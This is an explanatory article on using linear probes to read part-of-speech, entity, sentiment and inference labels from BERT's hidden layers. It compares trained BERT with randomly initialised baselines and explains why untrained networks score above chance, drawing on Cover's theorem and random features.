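# Linear separability of task labels in BERT's hidden layers, compared with an untrained BERT

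## BERT, linear probes and the untrained baseline

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Other programs use these vectors to classify the text, search it or answer questions about it. Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. The training data had no labels showing which words were nouns, which names belonged to companies or which film reviews were favourable, but a very simple classifier can often recover such labels from the vectors inside the network.

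A linear classifier can recover a good share of the task labels from the hidden layers of a BERT with random weights. A trained BERT's score is therefore weak evidence that it learned grammar and meaning from word prediction alone, unless it is compared with an untrained BERT's score. The difference between the two scores is called the gap, and its size depends on the task, the classifier and the exact comparison.

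### From text to thirteen sets of vectors

BERT first splits a text into tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the model in *BERT*, using a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens called WordPieces. Common words are single tokens, but BERT splits rarer ones into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". A special classification token (CLS) precedes every input, and a separator token marks the boundary when the input has two texts.

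Each token then receives a vector that is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second text. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models and the usual subject of probing experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. These input embeddings, called layer 0, contain no information about the neighbouring words. For example, "fine" is a noun in "she paid the parking fine" and an adjective in "the weather here is fine", but it has the same layer-0 vector in both because it is the fifth word each time.

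The 12 transformer blocks that follow add context to each token's vector. In each block, self-attention gives every position a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, to its left and to its right. A small network then transforms each position's vector separately. The block outputs a new vector of 768 numbers for every token, and these vectors are the hidden states of that layer. Layer 0 and the 12 blocks together give 13 sets of vectors, so a ten-token input produces 13 × 10 × 768 = 99,840 numbers. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and about a fifth of them, roughly 23 million (30,000 × 768), are in the token embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

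### Pre-training without task labels

BERT's main training objective is masked language modelling. The training program selects 15% of the token positions at random, and the network has to predict the original token at each selected position from the last hidden state at that position. A mask token replaces the original at 80% of the selected positions, a random token replaces it at 10%, and the original stays at the other 10%. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy" with the last word selected. The network then usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes a random replacement such as "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence.

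The two 10% cases matter for probing because they require BERT to maintain a context-dependent representation of every token, including unmasked ones. Any ordinary-looking token might be a random replacement, and nothing in the input marks which ones are. Probing experiments read the representations of unmasked tokens, since their input sentences contain no mask tokens.

The second objective is next-sentence prediction. The network receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the corpus, which is true half the time. It makes this prediction from the CLS token, with 97% to 98% accuracy. Training ran for a million steps, about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words.

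In both objectives the correct answer comes from the text itself, with no part-of-speech tags, entity types, sentiment labels or entailment labels. The corpus contains sentences stating that some firm is a company or that some film is a failure, but BERT is trained on them only as more words to predict. Next-sentence prediction comes closest to a task label because it concerns a relation between two texts, but a sentence can follow another without being implied by it. Developers normally use labels later, in fine-tuning, when they continue to train all the weights on labelled examples. Probing skips that step and keeps BERT's weights frozen.

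### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that takes one hidden state $h$ and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of 768 weights for each label, and $b$ has one number for each label. Multiplying a row by $h$ and adding the matching entry of $b$ gives a score for that label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) uses this form of probe with label sets that include a coarse set of 17 part-of-speech tags. On BERT-base, a probe for those 17 tags has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 parameters, about one for every 8,400 in BERT-base itself. A two-label sentiment probe has 1,538 parameters.

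A linear probe separates any two labels with a hyperplane, the flat surface on which their scores are equal. The usual argument for such a simple probe is that it can add little computation of its own. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) chose linear probes in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* to measure what is easy to extract from each layer. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem, with no inferior local optima, so a difference between two layers is unlikely to come from a lucky training run.

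The name "linear probe" comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate classifier to each layer of several image networks and compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach back to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. These probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output, so it is unsurprising that deeper layers did better. A probe on BERT predicts labels that BERT was not trained to predict, so there is no such reason to expect the last layer to be the best one.

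### Two senses of linear separability

Strictly speaking, a finite set of labelled vectors is linearly separable if hyperplanes divide the classes without error. In 768 dimensions, any division of 769 points into two classes is separable, provided that the points have no accidental alignments. A random division is more likely than not to be separable if there are fewer than 1,538 points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives in the study of neural networks, uses 1,000 sentences in one of its sentiment experiments and trains each probe on 900 of them in ten-fold cross-validation. Coin-flip labels on those 900 sentences would almost certainly be separable too.

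Researchers therefore report how well the probe predicts the labels of examples it did not train on. If the labels were assigned by coin flip, the probe can't predict them better than chance. Alain and Bengio also consider held-out loss more meaningful, and they warn that results from an overfitted probe are worthless. A probe can also get 97% of new words right even when a few annotation errors among tens of thousands of hand-annotated sentences rule out strict separation. "Linear separability" in BERT's layers nearly always refers to held-out prediction.

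When a task labels individual words, a probe can score well on held-out sentences by memorising each word's usual tag, because most of the words also occur in the training sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this effect with a control task that gives each word type a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. On the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs (networks that read a sentence word by word), a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference of 26.0 points is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

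So even a linear probe memorises a lot, though much less than a larger probe does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check a high probe score. Belinkov points out that selectivity suits word-level labels, but that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. The comparison with an untrained network therefore matters more for sentence tasks.

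### The four tasks

| Task | Example and label | Usual data | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | "Soon she was running the office": "running" is a verb, "office" a noun | Penn Treebank, English Web Treebank, OntoNotes | Accuracy per word |
| Named entity recognition | "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad": organisation, person, location | CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes | F1 |
| Sentiment classification | "A warm and very funny film": positive | SST-2, IMDb | Accuracy |
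| Natural language inference | "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is making music": entailment | MNLI | Accuracy |

The tagging example comes from *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), and the diplomat example from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. The Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated newspaper text, has 45 tags and separates "running" from "ran", whereas both are tagged as verbs in the 17-tag set, so scores on the two are not interchangeable.

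Named entity recognition has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the full task, the probe labels every token, and most tokens are not part of a name. A probe that always predicted "no entity" would have high accuracy without finding any names, so researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted entities that are right) and recall (the share of real entities that the probe finds). In the easier version, the experimenter marks the name and the probe only has to predict its type. For example, in *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) mark "Disney" in a sentence and the probe has to predict the label "organization".

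SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, while IMDb contains whole reviews. In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences. The second may follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). If the second sentence of the pair in the table were "The stage is empty", the label would be contradiction, and if it were "The man is famous", the label would be neutral.

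A word label needs one vector per word, so when BERT splits a word into pieces, experimenters have to reduce the pieces' vectors to one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues average them, while Devlin and colleagues use the first. A sentence label needs one vector for the whole input, and the choice of method matters more here. Experimenters can average the hidden states of all tokens in a layer (mean pooling) or use only the CLS token's vector, as developers do when they fine-tune BERT. Devlin and colleagues caution that without fine-tuning, the CLS vector is "not a meaningful sentence representation", because pretraining used it only for next-sentence prediction.

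The choice between the CLS token and an average over tokens also affects the baseline. At layer 0 the CLS vector is identical for every input, so a probe on it can do no better than always predicting the most common label. The layer-0 average already reflects which words the sentence contains, so a study that uses the CLS token can report a much larger rise from layer 0 than one that averages, even with the same network and sentences.

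### What to subtract

The weakest useful baseline ignores the input and always predicts the majority class. Beating it shows that the hidden states carry some information about the label, whatever its source. Random guessing is too weak a baseline because a probe can learn which labels are common even from meaningless input. *Probing with Noise* (2022) isolates this effect by training a probe on randomly generated vectors, which can teach it only the class frequencies. For tagging, Zhang and Bowman use a much stronger baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of the related model RoBERTa, assigns each word type a fixed random vector and fits a linear classifier to these vectors, so the classifier can use only word identity.

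The fully untrained baseline is BERT's architecture with all weights random, including the embeddings, tested with the same probe at the same layer as the trained model. Comparing the two shows how much pre-training adds to the information the architecture passes on anyway. That information is substantial, because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. Zhang and Bowman reported an early case with LSTMs and a non-linear probe. On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one when the probe was trained on all the labelled data, but fell below the most-frequent-tag rule with 1% of the data. The gap between trained and untrained networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the probe's training set.

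Later work ran the same comparison on BERT. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) compares BERT-base with a single randomised copy on three tagging datasets, using linear and other probes. However, a different randomised copy might score higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses 100 random reinitialisations of BERT-base for sentiment and for tagging, so it is possible to count how many match the trained network.

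Static word vectors are usually harder to beat. They give each word the same vector in every sentence, so the gain over them measures what context adds. Liu and colleagues use GloVe, a set of vectors learned from word co-occurrence in 840 billion tokens of web text. Tenney and colleagues use the embeddings of the model under study, which for BERT are close to layer 0. Both kinds of vectors are similar for similar words, so a probe can often tag a word that was missing from its training data. But BERT's layer 0 is itself learned in pre-training, so the gain over it can be small even when pre-training taught the network a great deal, if most of what it learned is in the embeddings. This baseline can therefore mislead people who want to measure the effect of pre-training rather than the effect of context.

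The partly random model keeps the trained embeddings and has random weights above them. Comparing it with the fully trained model tests the narrower question of whether the trained blocks contribute anything beyond a random mixing of good word vectors. Tenney and colleagues built such a version of ELMo. It did clearly better than the embeddings alone, but the learned weights still accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement over the embeddings.

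This order of strength does not always hold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a counterexample from another language model, Pythia-160m, in which a linear probe estimates latitude and longitude from the vectors for place names. The probe explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone and about 38% after they had passed through random blocks, so the partly random model was the weaker baseline.

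### Three ways to state a gap

Even with the baseline settled, the same result can look large or small depending on the arithmetic. The numbers below are invented.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 96% | 80% |
| Untrained networks, average | 88% | 60% |
| Untrained networks, standard deviation | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy difference | 8 points | 20 points |
| Share of errors removed | 67% | 50% |
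| Standardised effect size | 16 | 4 |

The accuracy difference is the trained network's accuracy minus that of the untrained networks, and by this measure pre-training helped far more in task B. The share of errors removed divides that difference by the untrained networks' error rate. In task A, the untrained networks got 12% wrong and the trained one got 4% wrong, so pre-training removed two thirds of the errors, compared with half in task B. The standardised effect size divides the accuracy difference by the spread of scores among the untrained networks, and is four times as large for task A as for task B.

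None of these measures is the correct one. The plain difference is always small when the baseline is close to the maximum accuracy, because few points are left to gain. The share of errors removed corrects for this but assumes that 100% is attainable. If annotation errors cap task A at 97%, pre-training gained 8 of the 9 available points, or 89%. The effect size depends on how much the untrained networks vary, as well as on how much better the trained network is. If the untrained networks in task A had varied by 4 points, the same 8-point difference would have an effect size of 2. Other measures answer different questions. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including those needed to learn the probe, and conditional probing measures what a layer adds for a probe that already has the baseline vectors.

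The choice has affected how people read results. Using small non-linear probes, Tenney and colleagues found that ELMo's full vectors beat its context-free ones by 6.3 F1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 3.5 on entity labelling. The context-free vectors already scored above 90 on both tasks, so these gains removed 66% and 44% of the remaining errors, though they look modest next to the 15.4-point gain on labelling phrases.

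## Why an untrained transformer scores above chance

An untrained BERT scores above chance mainly because its random layers preserve the identity of the input words. The probe trains on correct labels, so it can learn which label usually goes with which word, and on many tasks that is enough to beat the majority class. Vector size also matters, because a probe with 768 numbers per token can fit almost any labels on a small training set. The probe can also combine the many nonlinear functions of the input that the random layers compute.

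### Looking up a word's usual label

Before training, each row of BERT's embedding table is a vector of 768 random numbers. Any two of these vectors are nearly orthogonal, because the cosine of the angle between them averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A probe can therefore respond to one word without responding much to the others.

Suppose that the probe's training data are "the dog sleeps", "the cat sleeps" and "a dog barks", all correctly tagged. Ignore word positions for now and give every word vector a length of 1. The noun row of the probe's matrix $W$ can then simply be the vector for "dog" plus the vector for "cat". The verb row is "sleeps" plus "barks", and the determiner row is "the" plus "a". The scores for four test words are:

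| Test word | Determiner | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| cat | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| barks | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 |
| horse | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

"About 0" here means an error of typically 0.05. The probe tags the new sentence "a cat barks" perfectly, using only the distinct vector that the network gives each word. It can only guess the tag for "horse", which was missing from the probe's training data, because that word's vector is nearly orthogonal to all three rows. In a trained BERT, the vector for "horse" resembles the vectors for "dog" and "cat", which would give it a high noun score. WordPieces help the untrained model a little, because an unseen word can share a piece such as "less" with a word in the training data.

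Lookup also makes mistakes on words with more than one tag. If "fine" was an adjective in three of its four training occurrences, the probe will label it an adjective in "she paid the parking fine" too. Lookup should therefore be at most about as accurate as always choosing each word's most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman found that random embeddings reach this accuracy when labels are plentiful. On the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, they scored 90.2%, against 89.9% for the most-frequent-tag rule, and trained embeddings did no better. With 1% of the labelled data, random embeddings fell to 79.1%, while the embeddings of the best language models still scored 89.7%.

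A linear probe can memorise less than Zhang and Bowman's probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. If the linear probe's weights for the noun tag were the plain sum of 2,000 word vectors, overlaps between the vectors would add noise of about 1.6 to a signal of 1. Training finds better weights than a plain sum and fits frequent words first, which helps because they make up most of any text. But the probe still memorises incompletely, which is consistent with the 71.2% that Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored on random tags.

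Word positions change this only slightly. In an untrained BERT, the position and segment vectors added to each word vector are also random. If all three have similar lengths, two occurrences of "dog" at different places in a text have a cosine of about 2/3, and two different words have a cosine of about 1/3. The 1/3 common to both pairs comes from the segment vector, which is constant, so the probe can cancel it with its bias.

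### How word identity survives twelve random blocks

Most probing results come from the layers above the embeddings, and the word's vector reaches those layers through residual connections. Each block adds the output of self-attention to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector, then rescales the sum (layer normalisation). It does the same with the output of the small network that follows.

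Without the residual connections, random attention would erase the differences between words almost at once. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that attention is close to uniform at random initialisation, because the small random weights give all pairs of tokens similar scores. Exactly uniform attention would give every position the same average of the whole sentence, so after one such step a probe would have to assign every word the same tag. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that under attention alone the token vectors converge exponentially to a common vector, and their bound gives the fastest convergence when attention is uniform. Layer normalisation can prevent complete collapse, but only for some choices of weights.

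Residual connections slow the mixing but don't stop it. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) shows that they prevent the token vectors from collapsing completely at any finite depth, though the vectors still align quickly over the first few layers. In *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep* (2023), Yu and Zhang extended BERT to 100 blocks with default random weights and measured the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies in their common mean. This share rose towards 1 with depth.

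Similar vectors can still carry distinct information. Yu and Zhang note that a set of token vectors can have a similarity of 0.99 and still be numerically full-rank, so no token's vector is a linear combination of the others. A probe can in principle subtract what the tokens have in common and magnify the small differences that remain. It needs more labelled examples to do this, because the common part changes from sentence to sentence and acts as noise in the lookup. BERT-base also has only 12 blocks, far fewer than the number at which Yu and Zhang saw near-total similarity.

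Random mixing has a benefit as well, since it gives each token's vector some information about the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman's results for an untrained two-layer LSTM show both effects:

| Vectors from the untrained network | All labelled data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 90.2% | 88.3% | 79.1% |
| First layer | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Second layer | 90.5% | 85.0% | 68.7% |
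| Most-frequent-tag rule, for comparison | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the first layer beats the embeddings by 3.5 points. The probe has enough examples to memorise combinations of words, such as "fine" after "parking". With 1% of the data, too few combinations recur, and each random layer lowers the score. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to recover the neighbouring words from a hidden state. Classifiers recovered them better from the untrained LSTMs than from any trained LSTM. LSTMs mix context differently from BERT, so these results don't give figures for BERT, but the same trade-off between context and noise should apply.

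The lookup also works for labels on whole sentences. If the experimenter averages the token vectors, the probe's score for the sentence is the average of its scores for the words, so "funny" can count towards a positive review and "dull" against it. The CLS token gives a similar result in an untrained BERT. Its vector is the same for every input at layer 0, but one block of nearly uniform attention adds a transformed average of all the token vectors to it. Experiments on entailment with random sentence encoders rely on the same property.

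### Why a small sample is separable whatever its labels

A probe can also fit a small training set perfectly when the labels are coin flips, as in the 900-sentence example above. Thomas Cover, then at Stanford Research Institute, worked out in the 1960s how often this is possible, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take $p$ points with $N$ coordinates each, and count the ways of dividing them into two classes that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The number is

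$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

The proof adds one point at a time. Each separable division of the first $p$ points yields two divisions of $p+1$ points if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because tilting that hyperplane slightly puts the point on either side. Otherwise, it yields only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of divisions that yield two is $C(p,N-1)$. This gives $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$, and repeating the step down to a single point produces the formula.

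The count is easy to check for points in a plane. A line that need not pass through the origin has two weights and a bias, so $N=3$. Such a line can separate all 8 divisions of three points into two classes. It can separate 14 of the 16 divisions of four points, and if those points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the divisions that pair opposite corners. For six points, it can separate 32 of 64, or half.

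A linear probe on BERT-base has 768 weights and a bias for a two-way label, so $N=769$. This accounts for the two thresholds given earlier. For up to 769 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so $C(p,N)=2^p$, and for 1,538 points it includes exactly the lower half of them. The change between the two regimes is abrupt:

| Number of points | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
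| 769 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

With only a few hundred training sentences, the probe could also perfectly fit labels for whether each sentence has an odd number of letters. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence of what BERT encodes, whether its weights are trained or random.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked what such a fit implies for a new point. He called the new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels put it in different classes. With 1,538 training points and a random separable labelling, his formula gives a 96% chance, approximately, that a new point is ambiguous. The probe's prediction for an ambiguous point depends on which of the fitting hyperplanes training produced. Cover's theorem therefore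 explains high training scores but not held-out scores above chance, which require a relation between the vectors and the labels, such as the one that word lookup uses.

The exact figures are upper limits for real hidden states, which are rarely in general position. Layer normalisation makes the 768 numbers in each vector of an untrained BERT sum to zero, which removes one dimension. Repeated words can reduce capacity much more, because a probe cannot separate two identical vectors with different labels. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to data that occupy only part of the space. Capacity then depends on the number of dimensions the data span, so vectors confined to a 100-dimensional subspace would have a capacity of about 200 points. Even so, many probing datasets are so small that the training score is uninformative.

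### Random features and what they leave out

Besides preserving word identities that a probe can use for lookup, the random network computes nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these random functions, a linear probe can approximate many targets that are not linear in the input. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use this classical result in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* to question what successful probes show.

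Their proposition concerns $k$ quantities that a probe should recover from $d$ random features, each drawn independently and bounded in size by $K$. It assumes that each quantity is a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn. A number $R$ limits how large those weights must be, so it is small for targets that suit the features and large for complicated ones. If

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

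then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof replaces the average over all possible features with an average over the $d$ features actually drawn. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$.

For one target with $K=1$, $R^2=5$ and both tolerances at 0.1, 500 features are enough. If $R^2$ is 500, the same guarantee requires 50,000, far more than BERT's 768. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect every label to be readable from an untrained BERT. It also guarantees only that a good readout exists, not that a probe will find it from a limited number of labelled examples. The numbers in a BERT vector are also not independent draws, since they are all computed from the same earlier layers.

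Kutluozen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with two hidden quantities, the coordinates of a random point in a square. A fixed random map turned each point into 256 cosine values, and a two-layer network turned those into features. They then measured how well a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these features, using R², the share of variance a prediction explains. With random weights, R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. By that width, the probe did about as well on the random network as on one trained to output the coordinates.

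Their alternative measure, reverse predictivity, reverses the regression by fitting a linear map from the known quantities to all the features. It reports the share of the features' variance that the map explains. A forward probe can succeed even when the signal is a small part of the representation, but reverse predictivity is high only if the quantities account for much of the representation. For example, if two of a vector's 768 numbers are the coordinates and the other 766 are unrelated, all with equal variance, the forward probe is perfect but reverse predictivity is 2/768, or about 0.003. In the simulation, the random network levelled off at about 0.2. The trained network reached 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not, although the forward probe was perfect in both cases.

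The tests on real models all concern vision, so they provide no figures for BERT. The main test used DINOv3-B/16, an image transformer that also has 768 numbers per vector, and trained a linear probe to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The trained model reached an R² of 0.88 and a randomly initialized copy 0.33. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the random copy's score to 0.66, so an untrained baseline can look much weaker than it is if the probe's settings don't suit it. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one, a much larger ratio than the forward probe gave. However, on two other image benchmarks the trained model had the better forward score but the lower reverse score, so reverse predictivity isn't a simple measure of how much a model has learned.

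Random transformers can also carry out algorithms if their inputs are suitably encoded. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the random inner layers of two-layer models and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the models scored 100% on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and checking whether parentheses balance.

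Training only the output layer, and not the input vectors, is much closer to linear probing, and it worked far less well. Accuracy was 92.3% on parentheses but 27.3% on ten-digit addition. On addition modulo 199, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 199, accuracy was 47.9% on the training examples and 0.4% on new ones, which is about the level of random guessing. The random layers could support the addition only when the input vectors were trained too, and probing an untrained BERT leaves those vectors unchanged.

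## Part-of-speech tagging

Part-of-speech tagging has the strongest baselines of the four tasks, because most words in a text have their most common tag. A linear probe on BERT's layer 0, where the vectors contain no information about the rest of the sentence, tags about 90% of newspaper words correctly. A probe on the best hidden layer reaches 97%. The gap between BERT and untrained networks ranges from 3 percentage points in one experiment to almost 40 in another, and much of this variation comes from how easily each probe could memorise words.

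### Accuracy at each layer

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to every layer of a cased BERT-base model. They used the Penn Treebank, which is newspaper text, and the English Web Treebank, which contains blogs, emails, reviews and similar writing.

| Vectors | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90.49% | 83.93% |
| Layer 0 | 89.99% | 86.77% |
| Layer 1 | 93.80% | 90.58% |
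| Layer 2 | 95.76% | 93.72% |
| Layer 3 | 96.08% | 94.30% |
| Layer 4 | 96.57% | 94.58% |
| Layer 5 | 96.68% | 94.93% |
| Layer 6 | **96.95%** | 95.15% |
| Layer 7 | 96.92% | 95.12% |
| Layer 8 | 96.80% | **95.21%** |
| Layer 9 | 96.68% | 94.94% |
| Layer 10 | 96.54% | 94.51% |
| Layer 11 | 96.40% | 94.31% |
| Layer 12 | 96.09% | 93.86% |

The first two blocks account for more than 80% of the total rise above layer 0 on both datasets. After that the curve is so flat that the exact position of the peak means little. Layers 5 to 9 are all within 0.3 points of the best score, and on web text the difference between layers 6 and 8 is about 15 words in a test set of 25,000. The decline towards layer 12 is larger, at 0.9 points on newspaper text and 1.4 on web text.

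Context helps more on web text than on newspaper text, but how much more depends on the static baseline. BERT's best layer beats GloVe by 6.5 points on newspaper text and 11.3 on web text, and it beats layer 0 by 7.0 and 8.4. Web text has more misspellings and rare words, and BERT's WordPieces probably help there. Liu and colleagues represented a split word by the vector of its last piece, so an ending such as "ing" still gave the probe some evidence of an unfamiliar word's part of speech.

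A gain over layer 0 can also be small because layer 0 is unusually accurate. ELMo's context-free layer scored 93.31% on the Penn Treebank because ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, which include each word's suffix. Context added only 4.0 points, compared with 7.0 in BERT, although ELMo's best layer, at 97.26%, was slightly more accurate than BERT's.

There was little room for improvement. The best specialised tagger without pre-training scored 97.96% on the Penn Treebank, so BERT's layer 6 covers 87% of the distance from layer 0 to that tagger. BERT gains far more on CCG supertagging, a related task with a weaker baseline. Its tag set is much larger, and each label describes how a word combines with the words around it. The probe's score rose 22 points, from 71.45% at layer 0 to 93.67% at layer 8.

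### Words with more than one possible tag

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that 89% of tags in its OntoNotes data were already correct at layer 0. The paper treated these cases as uninteresting and looked for ambiguous sentences instead. Overall accuracy includes both these cases and the ambiguous ones, so it understates what context contributes.

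The test set below is invented. It has 10,000 words, 60% of which have only one possible tag, and its totals are close to the Penn Treebank scores for layers 0 and 6.

| Kind of word | Number | Correct at layer 0 | Correct at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible tag | 6,000 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Ambiguous, with its usual tag here | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,050 |
| Ambiguous, with a less usual tag here | 900 | 0 | 750 |
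| All words | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,700 (97%) |

The layer-0 probe gives a word such as "fine" its usual tag in every sentence, so it is wrong whenever the word has a different tag. Across all ambiguous words, accuracy rises from 77.5% to 95%. On the 900 words with a less common tag, it rises from zero to 83%. The overall difference is only 7 points because these words are a small part of the text.

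If accuracy on unambiguous words stays the same, the gain on ambiguous words is the overall gain divided by those words' share of the text, which here is 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 points. A 3-point overall gap over an untrained network would likewise mean a 7.5-point gap on ambiguous words. Real layers also differ on words missing from the probe's training data, so part of the 7 points may come from those words. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* removes the items that a probe could memorise, and its results are below, under named entity recognition.

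One sentence that Tenney and colleagues examined begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China Today" is a television network here, but their BERT converts all text to lower case, so capital letters give no clue. The probe tagged "today" as a common noun in the early layers and as a proper noun in later layers, where the probe for entity types also changed its label to organisation. A lookup of the usual tag for "today" could not make that correction.

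### The gap over untrained networks

The gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on how many labelled sentences are used to train the probe. Zhang and Bowman tested this with a non-linear probe on the 45 Penn Treebank tags. The trained network in the table is a bidirectional LSTM language model trained on 63 million sentences, and all the figures are for the first layer.

| Labelled sentences | Trained | Untrained | Gap | Share of errors removed |
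|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 40,000) | 96.7% | 93.7% | 3.0 points | 48% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 90.5% | 5.5 points | 58% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 20.3 points | 80% |

When the probe is trained on only 1% of the labels, it loses 1.9 points on the trained network and 19.2 on the untrained one. With only 400 sentences to memorise from, the probe depends on similar words having similar vectors, which only the trained network provides.

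However, the first layer's advantage over the same language model's trained embeddings shrinks with fewer labels, from 6.1 points with all the data to 5.1 with 1%. Trained embeddings already group similar words, so a probe on them also learns quickly. A later section covers description length and conditional probing, which address the dependence on training size and on the baseline.

Training does not always improve accuracy. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence. With all the labelled data, the first layer of an autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences scored 91.7%, 2.0 points below the untrained network. An autoencoder can succeed by copying words without grouping them by grammatical role. A bidirectional language model trained on only 1 million sentences scored 96.1%. The positive gap for language models therefore comes from learning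 to predict words, and more text adds relatively little.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap for ELMo, also an LSTM language model. On the English Web Treebank, ELMo's second layer scored 94.52% when trained and 55.89% when untrained, a gap of 38.6 points. Zhang and Bowman's gap at the second layer was 6.4 points with all the data. The networks differ in several ways, and so do the probes. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe and roughly a fifth as much labelled text, both of which make memorisation harder.

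#### Multilingual BERT on 247 tasks

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, ran the comparison on transformers. They used mBERT, a BERT-base trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa, a related multilingual model. Their probes predicted the case, gender, number or tense of a marked word rather than its word class. In "I read your letter yesterday", for example, the marked word is "read" and the label is past tense. The 247 tasks cover 42 languages.

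Each task had only 2,000 training sentences, and no marked word occurred in both the training and the test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing whole marked words. The main probe had a small hidden layer and took a weighted sum of all the model's layers as input, but linear probes scored within 0.25 points of it on average.

| Model | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 90.4% | 91.8% |
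| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Fully random | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Majority class | 41.0% | 41.0% |

The gap over the fully random model is 23.4 points for mBERT and 21.7 for XLM-RoBERTa. These gaps are much wider than Zhang and Bowman's 3 points, probably in large part because the training sets are small and the test words are new.

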